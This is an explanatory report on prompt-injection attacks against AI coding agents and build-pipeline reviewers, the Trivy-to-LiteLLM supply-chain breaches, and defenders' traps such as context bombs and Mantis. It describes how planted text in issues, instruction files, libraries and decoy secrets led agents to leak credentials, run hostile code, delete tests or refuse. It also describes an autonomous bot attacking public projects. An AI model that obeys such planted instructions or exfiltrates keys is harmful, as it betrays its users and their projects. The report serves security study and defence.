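A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, better shows what auto mode adds. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of them with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. CAI's repair reached zero, but it was never tested on unseen attacks of this kind.

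The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but wanted more independent evidence. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) imagined an attack similar to Friendly Fire, in which a package includes instructions for the agent to install a second, malicious package before running the tests. He could not see how auto mode would prevent such an attack from stealing data.

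Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got hostile code to run under auto mode in most attempts, according to Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). The success rates were 60% to 80%, but Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* cautions that they come from only five runs per set-up. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

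Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps too.

### AI reviewers in build pipelines

In Friendly Fire, a person had to point the agent at the tampered library, but in a build pipeline, a stranger can often start the agent. Anthropic offers a version of Claude Code that checks every pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) for security flaws as soon as someone opens it. It runs as an automated job on GitHub, and Microsoft points out that the machine running the job may also hold the project's publishing keys. An attacker very likely obtained Cline's key through an AI bot in this way.

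In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published a set of attacks called "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how text that outsiders could post on GitHub made three products leak credentials: Anthropic's security reviewer, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Anthropic's reviewer could publish the stolen credentials as a finding in its review.

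All three companies confirmed the findings and paid rewards of between $100 and $1,337. Anthropic rated the flaw critical and removed one tool from the reviewer. Google added warnings to its agent's standing instructions. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of the design. Guan believes the attack on Anthropic's reviewer would still work in principle with different text, but did not attempt a full attack after the fix.

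Microsoft found another gap in Anthropic's GitHub software. Anthropic had kept secrets away from the commands the agent ran, but not from the tool it used to read files. In a laboratory test, planted text led the agent to reveal the key for its own AI service. Microsoft reported this on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files on 5 May. As with Windows Defender in 2017, the fault could be fixed quickly because it was specific, but the agent still had to read text written by strangers.

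Microsoft had begun looking into the problem after it saw injection attempts in public projects that used AI agents from several companies. In one case, planted text got a bot to prepare a change that would have added hostile code to a documentation website. The attacker seems to have been practising on a copy of a well-known project, and someone would still have had to accept the change, but the case shows that people other than researchers are trying this kind of attack.

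More flaws followed in August. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Novee used a single GitHub issue to compromise automated jobs that ran Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents. According to SC Media, the attack on Claude Code could run programs on GitHub's machine and potentially alter the project. Google's flaw received 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale.

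### Instructions inside the code under review

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested 11 attacks of this kind on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, using real GitHub jobs in temporary projects. At least one serious attack worked against each company's agent.

The researchers used real GitHub jobs because simulators missed most of the attack routes that worked. Of 69 routes, 14 worked on GitHub. The best of three established simulators identified four of those 14, and the other two identified none. The simulated machines lacked the access token that GitHub's software can leave on a real machine, so an attack designed to steal that token appeared to fail.

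The most serious attacks used the instruction files that coding agents load at startup and treat as coming from the project's owner. In the tested set-ups, the review job downloaded an outside contributor's proposed version of the project before the agent started. If that version included an instruction file, the agent took guidance from the person whose work it was supposed to check.

Text planted in a pull request or issue worked against only three of nine models: GPT-4o mini and two of Google's Gemini Flash models. When placed in an instruction file, both attacks the researchers tried worked against seven of the nine, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. Training models to distrust strangers' messages therefore helps little if the scaffolding presents a stranger's file as the owner's. Milanov and Khlaaf also got a version of Friendly Fire to work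 through an instruction file.

One of the two attacks stole credentials, while the other only affected the agent's judgement. The researchers submitted code with a security flaw, which Claude reported when there was no planted file but missed when there was one.

Each test had only five runs, and five failed attacks in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 43%, so Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 may be less resistant than they look. The results also depend on the settings. GitHub normally withholds a project's stored secrets from jobs started by an outsider's pull request, but the researchers tested Gemini with a setting that supplies them. Projects that want every outside contribution reviewed automatically have a reason to choose the same setting.

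### How many projects are exposed

In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 GitHub job files that mention Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. Many of those jobs may be safe, for example because only trusted people can start them.

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) scanned 13,392 jobs that use AI and identified 496 (3.7%) that an outsider could exploit, 343 of them previously unknown. They confirmed these by examining the jobs rather than attacking the projects, so some may be harder to exploit in practice. The scan also missed some vulnerable jobs.

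Attackers could get in through issues in 86.5% of the vulnerable jobs and through pull requests in 10.1%, so most of the exposed agents are probably bots that sort or summarise messages, like Cline's, rather than code reviewers. In 84.5% of cases, the model's answer went into a later script, which an attacker could therefore influence even if the model had no tools. Only 21 of 1,033 ready-made AI components for GitHub jobs included a control on who could start them. By the time Wang and colleagues published, maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the newly found cases.

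### What stopped the attacks

Isbarov and colleagues also measured several defences, using nine attacks that arrive through pull requests and five ordinary review tasks.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 5 | Attacks that still worked, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't store GitHub's access token with the code | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove documentation and instruction files before the review | 4 | 3 |
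| The three defences above together | 4 | 2 |
| Review only trusted contributors' work | 4 | 0 |
| All four defences together | 3 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not accept changes | 4 | 9 |

The first defence takes one line in a settings file and had no downside in these tests, so every project might as well adopt it. Reviewing only trusted contributors' work stopped all nine attacks, but it leaves strangers' code, which most needs automatic review, without any. The three defences with smaller drawbacks, used together, still let an attacker run up the project's AI bill or use the pull request's description to get a bad change approved.

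### Who approved the action

The cases differ most in who, if anyone, had to approve what the agent did.

| Case | What the agent read | What it could do | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | A web page from the server it was testing | Run commands on the tester's computer | Nobody |
| Friendly Fire | A tampered library | Run commands on the user's computer | A classifier |
| Comment and Control: Anthropic and Google | Text posted by strangers on GitHub | Run commands on a machine holding credentials | Nobody |
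| Comment and Control: Copilot | An issue written by a stranger | Run commands on a machine holding credentials | A person assigned the issue, not each command |
| GitInject | A stranger's pull request or issue | Read files, post reviews and often run commands | Nobody |

A person had to approve Copilot's task, but did so without knowing what the agent would do with it. Maintainers face the same problem in projects that require them to approve each AI review before it starts. Isbarov and colleagues did not test this arrangement because refusing approval blocks the review along with every attack, while granting it makes the attacks possible again. To decide safely, a maintainer would first have to search the contribution for planted text, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

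Limiting what an agent can run is more dependable than requiring approval for its commands. CAI and the agents in Friendly Fire could not have started a hostile program if they had been unable to run commands. A penetration tester is of little use without that ability, but many code reviews only require reading the code.

As with log-reading agents, limiting a reviewer's tools doesn't prevent false verdicts. An attacker who gets the reviewer to overlook hostile code doesn't need to steal a publishing key, because the project will publish the code itself if a maintainer trusts the review and accepts the change.

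## How one breached security tool led to the next: Trivy and LiteLLM in 2026

A stolen publishing key lets an attacker put malicious code on other people's machines, and those machines may hold more publishing keys. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used this method to move from Trivy, a security scanner, to LiteLLM, a popular piece of AI software, in under five days.

Trivy, from Aqua Security, is an ordinary vulnerability scanner that checks software for known flaws. LiteLLM is a gateway that gives applications a single connection to many AI services, so it usually holds keys to several of them. Neither is an AI model, but the case is relevant to defensive AI because AI code reviewers often run in the same build pipelines as Trivy, close to the same keys.

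### The first stolen token

Between 21 February and 2 March, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public projects for automated jobs that an outsider could exploit. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) lists seven targets, including Microsoft and Datadog projects. The article says in one place that the bot ran its code on at least four of them, and in another that the number was at least six.

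One target used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review code. The bot twice replaced the instruction file that the reviewer loads at startup, a kind of attack that worked against most models in the GitInject tests. Claude detected the planted instructions both times and warned the maintainers. The project had also given the reviewer no tool for changing files, so it could not have carried out most of the instructions.

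Trivy had an automated job that ran code from outsiders' pull requests with access to the project's secrets. On 27 February someone used it to steal a token for one of Aqua's automated accounts. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) found that at least 33 automated jobs across Aqua's public projects relied on this token. Intruders soon deleted 178 Trivy releases and published a tampered version of its code editor extension. According to Aviatrix, the extension contained hidden prompts that made AI assistants on developers' computers gather information and try to upload it, much as the Nx malware had done.

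The timing suggests that someone other than hackerbot-claw stole the token, though Sharma and others attribute the theft to hackerbot-claw. Robert reproduces a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer drew up from GitHub's audit logs. It shows unauthorised use of the token starting about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw opened its pull request. BoostSecurity suspects that a different account stole the token and thinks hackerbot-claw used it the next day. Nobody has established whether TeamPCP ran either account. An AI agent may therefore have had no part in the theft that started the chain. Exploiting the flaw didn't require one, since anyone with a GitHub account could open a pull request.

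### The credentials Aqua missed

Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. According to CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), the Trivy team cancelled the credentials it knew the intruder had, but the intruder carried on through another user and token. The same token reappeared in the attack of 19 March. Microsoft (2026) also traces that attack to access left over from the earlier incident.

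Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* explains that the team did not cancel all its credentials at once and took a few days to replace them. During that time, an intruder with one working token could have copied the new credentials as the team issued them. Cancelling all the old credentials before issuing new ones avoids this risk, but it also stops every automated job that depends on them.

### The tampered scanner

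Many projects run Trivy through a ready-made GitHub component and name the version they want. The version name is a label that points to code, and anyone with enough access to the component's project can point it at different code. At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers redirected 76 of the component's 77 version labels to tampered code, so a project that had named the same version for years could receive the malware without updating anything. The attackers also used Aqua's release job to publish a tampered version of the Trivy program.

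The malware searched the machine for passwords, cloud keys and publishing keys, sent them to the attackers, and then let the real scan run. According to an analysis by the security company CrowdStrike, cited by Trend Micro, the scan produced its normal output, so nobody reading the results had a reason to be suspicious.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says the team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC. But the same page lists the tampered GitHub component as available until 05:40 the next morning, about 12 hours after the attack began.

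GitGuardian tried to count the projects that had run it. The company identified 30,353 public projects that used the component and had changed their automated jobs since the start of the year, then checked the logs of jobs that ran during those 12 hours. The logs of 474 projects (1.6%) recorded a tampered version. The true number is higher because private projects don't publish their logs.

### Why frequent scanning increased the risk

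A project received the malware only if it ran a scan during the 12 hours, so its risk depended on how often it scanned. A project that scanned once a week, at a random time, had about a 7% chance of running the malware (12 hours out of 168). One that scanned every build, with ten evenly spaced builds a day, would have run it about five times. Scanning every build is normally the more careful practice, because it catches flaws before a release.

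Developers also often put testing, scanning and publishing in one pipeline and let every step, including the scan, read the same stored secrets. Organisations give security tools unusually wide access because a scanner has to read whatever it checks. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) argues that TeamPCP chose these tools because of this access.

Scanning is still worthwhile. Projects that specified a fingerprint of the exact code they wanted, instead of a version label, could scan every build without running the tampered component, because nobody can redirect a fingerprint to different code. The most exposed organisations carefully checked their own software but trusted the scanner without checking it.

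### From one set of keys to the next

The stolen keys led to new breaches within about a day. On 20 March the security company Aikido detected CanisterWorm, a worm that used npm publishing keys from pipelines that had run Trivy. For each key, it looked up which packages the owner could publish and released tampered versions of them, 28 in the first minute. OpenSourceMalware counts more than 66 affected packages. Mini Shai-Hulud spread in much the same way.

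On 22 March the attackers returned to Aqua and published two more tampered versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a public store of packaged programs. They also exposed 44 of the company's internal projects. OpenSourceMalware traces the exposure to the token of an automated account with administrator rights over both the public and internal projects. The Trivy pipeline had used that account, and CloudSEK notes that investigators had not previously considered it compromised.

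On 23 March the attackers next targeted Checkmarx, another security company, putting nearly identical malware into GitHub components that run its scanners. Akamai (2026) says they appear to have used credentials from earlier attacks. OpenSourceMalware agrees but doesn't identify which ones, so this is the least certain step in the sequence.

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy as a security check, without pinning it to a specific version. The same pipeline held keys for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI and in two other registries. On 24 March, at 10:39 and 10:52 UTC, the attackers uploaded two tampered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing its release process. Both versions passed standard integrity checks because the attackers had published them with a genuine key.

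LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes the breach began with Trivy, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states it as fact. CloudSEK points out that nobody has published the records that would prove it, such as the log of the pipeline run in which the tampered scanner read the key. The inference is still strong, because LiteLLM's pipeline ran the scanner and held the key, and the malware in the two compromised LiteLLM releases closely matched the malware in Trivy.

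The second release ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. A mistake made it launch more and more copies of itself, which crashed the computer of Callum McMahon, a research scientist at the company FutureSearch. He had never knowingly installed LiteLLM, but a plugin for the AI code editor Cursor had fetched it. Defenders benefited from the attackers' programming error, as they had with the Amazon Q release.

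LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, and many later accounts repeat that figure. PyPI says it took two hours and 32 minutes to block them and counts more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits the download count much better. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which comes to only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes but about 258,000 in two hours and 32 minutes. The 119,000 downloads would be 46% of the larger total. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest.

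Three days later, the attackers published tampered versions of a package from the communications company Telnyx. They had most likely found its PyPI key on a machine that had installed LiteLLM.

The group also made money from the stolen keys by working with ransomware and extortion gangs, as Google Threat Intelligence Group reports.

### How many organisations were exposed

The first estimates of the attacks' scale came from people responding to them. In March, CyberScoop (2026) quoted Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, who knew of more than 1,000 affected cloud software environments and thought the total might grow by 10,000. SANS Internet Storm Center relayed an estimate from The Register that the attackers had taken data from about 500,000 machines.

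Better evidence appeared in August, when Hudson Rock (2026), a company that tracks stolen data, obtained a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files containing data the attackers had stolen. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 captures from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. The clues used to make these links included email addresses and server names in the captured settings (GitGuardian, 2026).

This method can miss victims and misidentify them. Many captures contained working passwords but no company name, so no count includes their owners and nobody can warn them. In one capture, the email address belonged to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the servers belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz.

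CloudSEK, using its own sources, reported more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 "potentially exposed" pipelines. The 434,000 figure is almost certainly a count of files, because The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) describes the same dataset as roughly 434,000 captured files. One pipeline can produce many files, so the number of pipelines is probably much smaller. CloudSEK stresses that it counted possible exposure, not confirmed victims.

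Much of the archive probably came through Trivy, although Hudson Rock attributes all of it to LiteLLM. NopalCyber (2026) reports CloudSEK's finding that most of the organisations were exposed through Trivy before the LiteLLM releases existed. GitGuardian's tests support this. The LiteLLM malware generally missed a pipeline's stored secrets unless developers had put them in environment variables, whereas the Trivy malware was designed to extract them from the machine's memory.

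### Three conditions for the loop

The attack spread wherever a tool took in material that an attacker could influence, held credentials that worked elsewhere, and produced output that other systems trusted. Trivy's pipeline ran strangers' code, held a token for Aqua's other projects, and produced releases that thousands of pipelines ran without checking. LiteLLM's pipeline used the newest Trivy release, held a PyPI key, and produced a package that other software installed automatically.

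The places where the attack stopped support this account. People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because it specified fixed versions of its components, which kept the tampered releases out. Aqua has found no sign that the attack reached its commercial products, which share no credentials with its GitHub projects and receive new Trivy code only after a delay and a review. Of the 1,907 packages GitGuardian examined that depend on LiteLLM, 202 had version limits that excluded the tampered releases, and the other 1,705 could have installed them.

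The table gives the main links and a step that would probably have cut each one.

| Link | What the attackers used | What it opened | What would have cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy's pipeline, 27 February | A job that ran outsiders' code | A token for Aqua's public projects | Keeping secrets out of that job |
| Trivy releases, 19 March | Credentials that Aqua had missed | Pipelines that ran Trivy | Cancelling all credentials at once |
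| npm worm, 20 March | npm keys from those pipelines | More than 66 packages | Scanning and publishing in separate jobs |
| Aqua's internal projects, 22 March | An automated account's token | 44 private projects | Separate accounts for public and internal work |
| Checkmarx, 23 March | Apparently, keys stolen earlier | Pipelines that ran its scanners | Cancelling exposed keys quickly |
| LiteLLM, 24 March | A PyPI key from its pipeline | Computers that installed LiteLLM | Fixing the version of Trivy, or keeping the key out of the scan |
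| Telnyx, 27 March | A PyPI key, probably taken through LiteLLM | Computers that installed the Telnyx package | A waiting period before installing LiteLLM |

Cancelling every credential on 1 March would have helped most, because every later step in the attack depended on the access that survived. Trivy's users could not cancel Aqua's credentials, so they could only limit what a tampered scanner would find or avoid running it.

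PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing a new release, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. A three-day wait would have blocked the tampered versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx, because PyPI removed each within four hours. It would have been less effective against the redirected Trivy labels, because those version numbers were already old.

PyPI also recommends replacing permanent publishing keys with ones that expire quickly. OpenSourceMalware claims this would have made LiteLLM's stolen key useless. It would have, but the same article says the attackers also took a GitHub token belonging to LiteLLM's chief executive. If the token gave them enough access to the project, they might still have published through its release job, as they had done at Aqua.

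A separate breach of LiteLLM in October also depended on a key that the team had never cancelled. The team had accidentally published this administrative key in May and deleted the file about three hours later. GitGuardian describes how an attacker used the key to obtain a GitHub token with owner-level access, then stole tokens from two more maintainers. The release process required a second person's approval, so the attacker approved the tampered release with a second maintainer's token. No source has linked this breach to the one in March.

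### Which links depended on AI

None of the links in the table required misleading an AI system. OpenSourceMalware notes that TeamPCP needed no new kind of exploit, only well-known weaknesses and fast automation. The attackers defaced Aqua's 44 internal projects in under two minutes, but an ordinary script can work at that speed. LiteLLM's connection with AI made it a more valuable target but no easier to breach.

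As part of the campaign, TeamPCP also used prompt injection against coding assistants and AI-based security scanners in March, according to Mandiant. Help Net Security reports that the group stole credentials for AI services and private AI data, but doesn't say which scanners it targeted or how often the injections worked. So criminals who already knew how to profit from a breached scanner were also trying to mislead AI scanners directly.

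An AI scanner could make the first condition easier to meet. TeamPCP had to steal Aqua's credentials and tamper with Trivy itself to turn it against its users. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone took control of Trivy through the code it was scanning. Hostile text in the scanned code may be enough to take control of an AI reviewer, as the attacks on GitHub's AI bots showed. The attacker would still need the reviewer to hold useful keys or its verdict to be accepted without a check.

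## How defenders use planted text against attackers' AI

An attacker who sends an AI agent into a company's systems has to let it read their contents, so the company can plant text there for it to read. The hostile web server that hijacked the CAI testing agent used the same weakness against a legitimate tester. Researchers have been trying planted text as a defence since 2024.

### Why an alarm isn't enough

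Defenders have long left decoys for intruders. One kind, called a canary, is a fake password, key or file that raises an alert when anyone opens or uses it, since employees are assumed to have no reason to. AI agents seem easier to catch this way than people. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* cites research by the security company Horizon3 in which 21 models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers.

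However, the agent keeps working after the alert. Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, had earlier run ten models in a test account on Amazon's cloud. Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, reports that the best of them took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and that the canaries gave defenders a head start of about eight minutes.

### The context-bombing experiment

In July 2026 Tracebit tested a canary that could also stop an attacker's AI agent. *Context Bombs* (Tracebit, 2026) describes a decoy secret containing a short text on a forbidden subject. When an agent reads the text, the model refuses to continue or the provider's filter cuts it off. The Hades malware used refusals in the same way to stop AI scanners.

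The test account held about 300 resources and ten deliberate attack routes. Tracebit gave each agent a low-privilege key, told it to act as a red teamer (a penetration tester), and asked it to do as much as it could without destroying anything. Tracebit scored 152 runs with five models, some in an account with no decoys and the rest in an account that was identical except for one decoy secret containing the planted text.

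| Model | Outcome | No decoy | Decoy with planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five | Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| All five | At least one attack route completed | 91% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least one attack route completed | 90% | 0% |
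| DeepSeek 4 Pro | At least one attack route completed | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | At least one attack route completed | 80% | 22% |

The subject of the planted text had to suit the model. Text about dangerous biology stopped the two Western models. The Chinese models, which Tracebit reached through Chinese providers, stopped more often at Chinese text on politically sensitive topics.

Reading the planted text once can end an agent's whole run, because the text stays in the record of the agent's steps. Once it is there, agents "are going to keep refusing," said Andy Smith, Tracebit's chief executive, according to The Indian Express' *What is context bombing*. An attacker who noticed could presumably start a new session and tell the agent to avoid that secret, but the alert would already have gone out.

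### What the control runs leave open

Because the control account had no decoys, the experiment measured the combined effect of the decoy and the text. A decoy can change an agent's behaviour even without planted text. Tracebit had found earlier that agents warned about possible deception were less likely to do the worst damage, so an agent that recognised a decoy might hold back. Still, the text probably caused most of the effect. In the earlier tests, agents went on to critical actions after touching ordinary canaries, and a fake password without planted text would be unlikely to take Opus from 93% to zero.

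The zero success rates are also uncertain. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 runs in each account, and no successes in 15 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%. But the fall in the success rate across all five models is much too large to be due to chance.

Tracebit chose its texts by trial and error. Most texts that made a model refuse in an empty conversation failed in the middle of an attack, when the model was also reading tens of thousands of tokens of other material. The company therefore screened candidates on agents doing routine technical work, and the main test used the texts that passed. The Indian Express wrongly describes this screening as the main test. As with CAI's repair, the results show how well a defence works against opponents its designers had already studied.

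For Opus, Tracebit also had an exemption from Anthropic's restrictions on hacking. A criminal customer without that exemption would probably have more trouble getting Opus to attack at all, so 93% is a high starting point.

Planted text can't stop an agent that never reads it. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small model ignored every decoy because it found a real leaked key first, and it exported the protected records in six requests. In 60 further sessions, another small model stole the records in all 20 where the leak was open and in none of the 20 where it was closed. In the last 20, a decoy key replaced the leak. The model again stole nothing, so the decoy prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did, but it let the system identify and cut off the attacker in 19 sessions. Ghifiardi used no planted instructions, and the models were much weaker than Tracebit's. Even so, it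 seems right for a company to close the weaknesses it knows about first and use traps for the ones it has missed.

### Mantis

The idea of using prompt injection against an intruder is older than context bombing. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system the researchers built for defenders who don't know which weakness an attacker will use. Mantis runs fake services that look easy to break into, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins, and sends its planted text only after the agent has exploited one of them. The exploit is some evidence of hostile intent, and the researchers found that an agent was easier to steer once it seemed to be making progress.

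In Mantis's passive mode, the planted text sent the attacker's agent into a fake file system where every folder contained more folders. Mantis could list thousands of them at a time, which raised the attacker's bill because AI providers charge by the amount of text a model reads. In the active mode, the text got the agent to run a program that gave the defender control of the attacker's computer.

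Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis with three hacking agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three training machines. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 134 of 150 attacks, or 89%. With Mantis, they succeeded in under 3%, and its countermeasures worked as intended about 95% of the time. The machines were rated "very easy", which made the test harder for Mantis, because an agent that quickly finds a real weakness may never touch a decoy. The counterattack was slightly more reliable than the endless folders because a single mistake by the agent was enough for it to work.

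### Newer models

Those percentages are a poor guide to the models that attackers can use now. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), fixed injected texts stopped working on the leading models around mid-2025. In *AgentDyn* (2026), simple injected texts succeeded in between 0% and 5% of tests on two GPT-5 models and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and texts adapted to the situation reached only 5.6%. Stronger adaptive attacks still work, but they search for wording that succeeds, and a defender usually gets one chance against an intruder's untested agent. Both papers studied ordinary agents, so an agent set up for hacking might be easier or harder to mislead.

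Defenders have responded with traps that don't rely on the agent obeying instructions. In October 2026, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* widened the term "context bomb" to include false leads and pointless work, and tested nine such traps on seven models. One was a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys. Some agents believed it and left those targets alone. This time the control accounts contained ordinary canaries, so the comparison isolates the effect of the traps.

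Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, gives the main results: the traps cut attack success by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. The 91% is a best case. The cost figure appears to be Tracebit's measure of spending per objective, which is

cost per objective = total spending, including failed runs ÷ objectives reached

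The cost per objective rises when agents spend more or achieve less. If a trap tripled spending and cut the number of objectives reached by three quarters, the cost per objective would be 12 times as high.

With all nine traps in place, OpenAI's Astra ran for nearly nine times as long and reached fewer than half as many objectives. But with only the fake report, it reached objectives sooner than in the control runs. A trap that delays one model can apparently help another, or help the same model when the accompanying traps change.

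These tests also depend on the agent treating the environment as a real company's. While building its test range, Tracebit found that agents sometimes identified the cloud environment as fake. It also found that its scoring program missed some completed attacks.

Another kind of trap identifies which AI model an attacker is using. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) made agents complete a task that could reveal their model, such as writing a short record of a change, to reach a decoy key. The system picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, based on what the agents declared and how they wrote. Since Tracebit's texts had to suit the model, this could help a defender choose the right text for the next attack.

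### How attackers can adapt

Tracebit has published its texts, so an attacker can filter out the exact strings before the agent sees them. Defenders could get past a simple filter with new wording, and the two sides could keep adapting to each other for a long time. Attackers' agents can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which the agent Rouxii recognised 19% of open-source decoy systems without help and 97% when given clues to look for.

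More simply, attackers can use a model that doesn't refuse. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that context bombing works only on agents with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run models without them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the provider's filter. They can also get an "abliterated" version, with weights altered to make refusals rare.

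Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reports that the July texts failed on both the ordinary and the abliterated version of Qwen3.8-27B, so abliteration wasn't what caused the failure. A new text that told the agent to halt stopped both versions in initial tests. Because the new text is plain prompt injection, it may fail on the models that context bombing stops best.

Attackers who switch to an abliterated model may end up with a less capable one. Across 82 runs, the abliterated model reached administrator access 2.3% of the time (consistent with one success in 43 runs) and the ordinary model 20.5% (consistent with eight in 39). Tracebit warns that the set-ups differed in other ways. Both rates are far below the 93% that Opus reached in July, though that was a separate test. For now, context bombing pushes attackers towards weaker models, but this advantage will shrink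 as open models improve.

### The defender's own agents and other bystanders

A company's own agents may trigger the traps too. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key still picked up the decoy key, used it and lost its access. Ghifiardi recommends treating an alert from a decoy key as strong but not conclusive evidence of an attack, and responding in ways that are easy to reverse, such as a 15-minute block.

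Tracebit suggests planting text that stops other providers' models but not the ones the company uses. It also argues that an agent fixing a fault will read only the one secret it needs, while an intruder will read them all. This is less true of security agents, because an agent investigating a canary alert has good reason to open the canary, and a refusal would stop the investigation.

The jqwik case shows what can happen when planted text goes to everyone, although the person who planted it wasn't defending against intruders. On 25 May 2026 Johannes Link, who maintains the Java testing library jqwik, released version 1.10.0 with a concealed instruction for coding agents to delete tests and code that used jqwik. A user found the instruction two days later, after an automated update. According to *protestware for coding agents* (Nesbitt, 2026), Link considers generative AI unethical, and the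 release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents.

The instruction put Link's own users at risk, including any who had not read the notes. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) warns that any pipeline that passed jqwik's test output to an agent could have triggered it. Reports of the damage conflict. ThreatCluster's *Jqwik Developer Embeds Bot-Targeted Code Deletion in Testing Framework* (2026) says users lost tests and logs, but Vermeer, who wrote Snyk's article, found that the effect seemed limited because some agents noticed the instruction and ignored it.

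Planted text that only made the agent refuse would have done less harm, because a stopped agent can be restarted but deleted work may be lost. Mantis also acts only after the agent has broken into something, which spares most innocent visitors.

### Stopping an agent and taking over its computer

Context bombing and the endless folders act on the agent through material on the defender's own systems. Mantis's active mode goes further and gives the defender control of another computer. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, describes both traps that disrupt an agent and exploits that could give the defender access to the attacker's machines.

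Such a counterattack, often called hacking back, is open to legal objection because the defender enters a computer without its owner's permission, just as the intruder did. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that legal and ethical concerns limit its use, and they tested only on isolated machines. *Say Shibboleth*, which has the same lead author, describes these methods as "not generally applicable" because they can count as hacking back.

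The computer running the attacking agent may not belong to the attacker. The Nx malware gave instructions to AI tools on its victims' computers, and the Binance thieves worked through an engineer's machine. In cases like these, a counterattack would break into another victim's computer. An agent that breaks into a decoy is doing something hostile, but the break-in doesn't show who owns the machine the agent runs on. Careful attackers can also keep their agent in a sandbox, so the people most exposed to a counterattack may be those who didn't know they were hosting an agent.

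Defenders can waste the agent's time without entering anyone's computer, but doing so can still cost an innocent person money. If the attacker is using a stolen key to an AI service, the key's owner pays for every folder the agent opens.

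## Limiting the damage, and whether defensive AI is worth its risks

Traps can slow an attacker's agent, but a company's own agents still have to read whatever attackers send them. Companies try to make hijacks rarer by training the models and filtering what the agents read. They can also assume that some hijacks will succeed, and limit what a hijacked agent can do.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

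Developers often test a defence by running a fixed collection of known attacks against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The reported attack success rates for most of them had been near zero. Automated searches repeatedly tried attacks, scored the results and varied the best ones. More than 500 people also attacked by hand in an online competition. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time.

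Marking outside content as data, for example, the kind of method that did so well in the tests by Ying and colleagues, let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The failure rate of a model trained to ignore planted instructions rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the other failed 71%.

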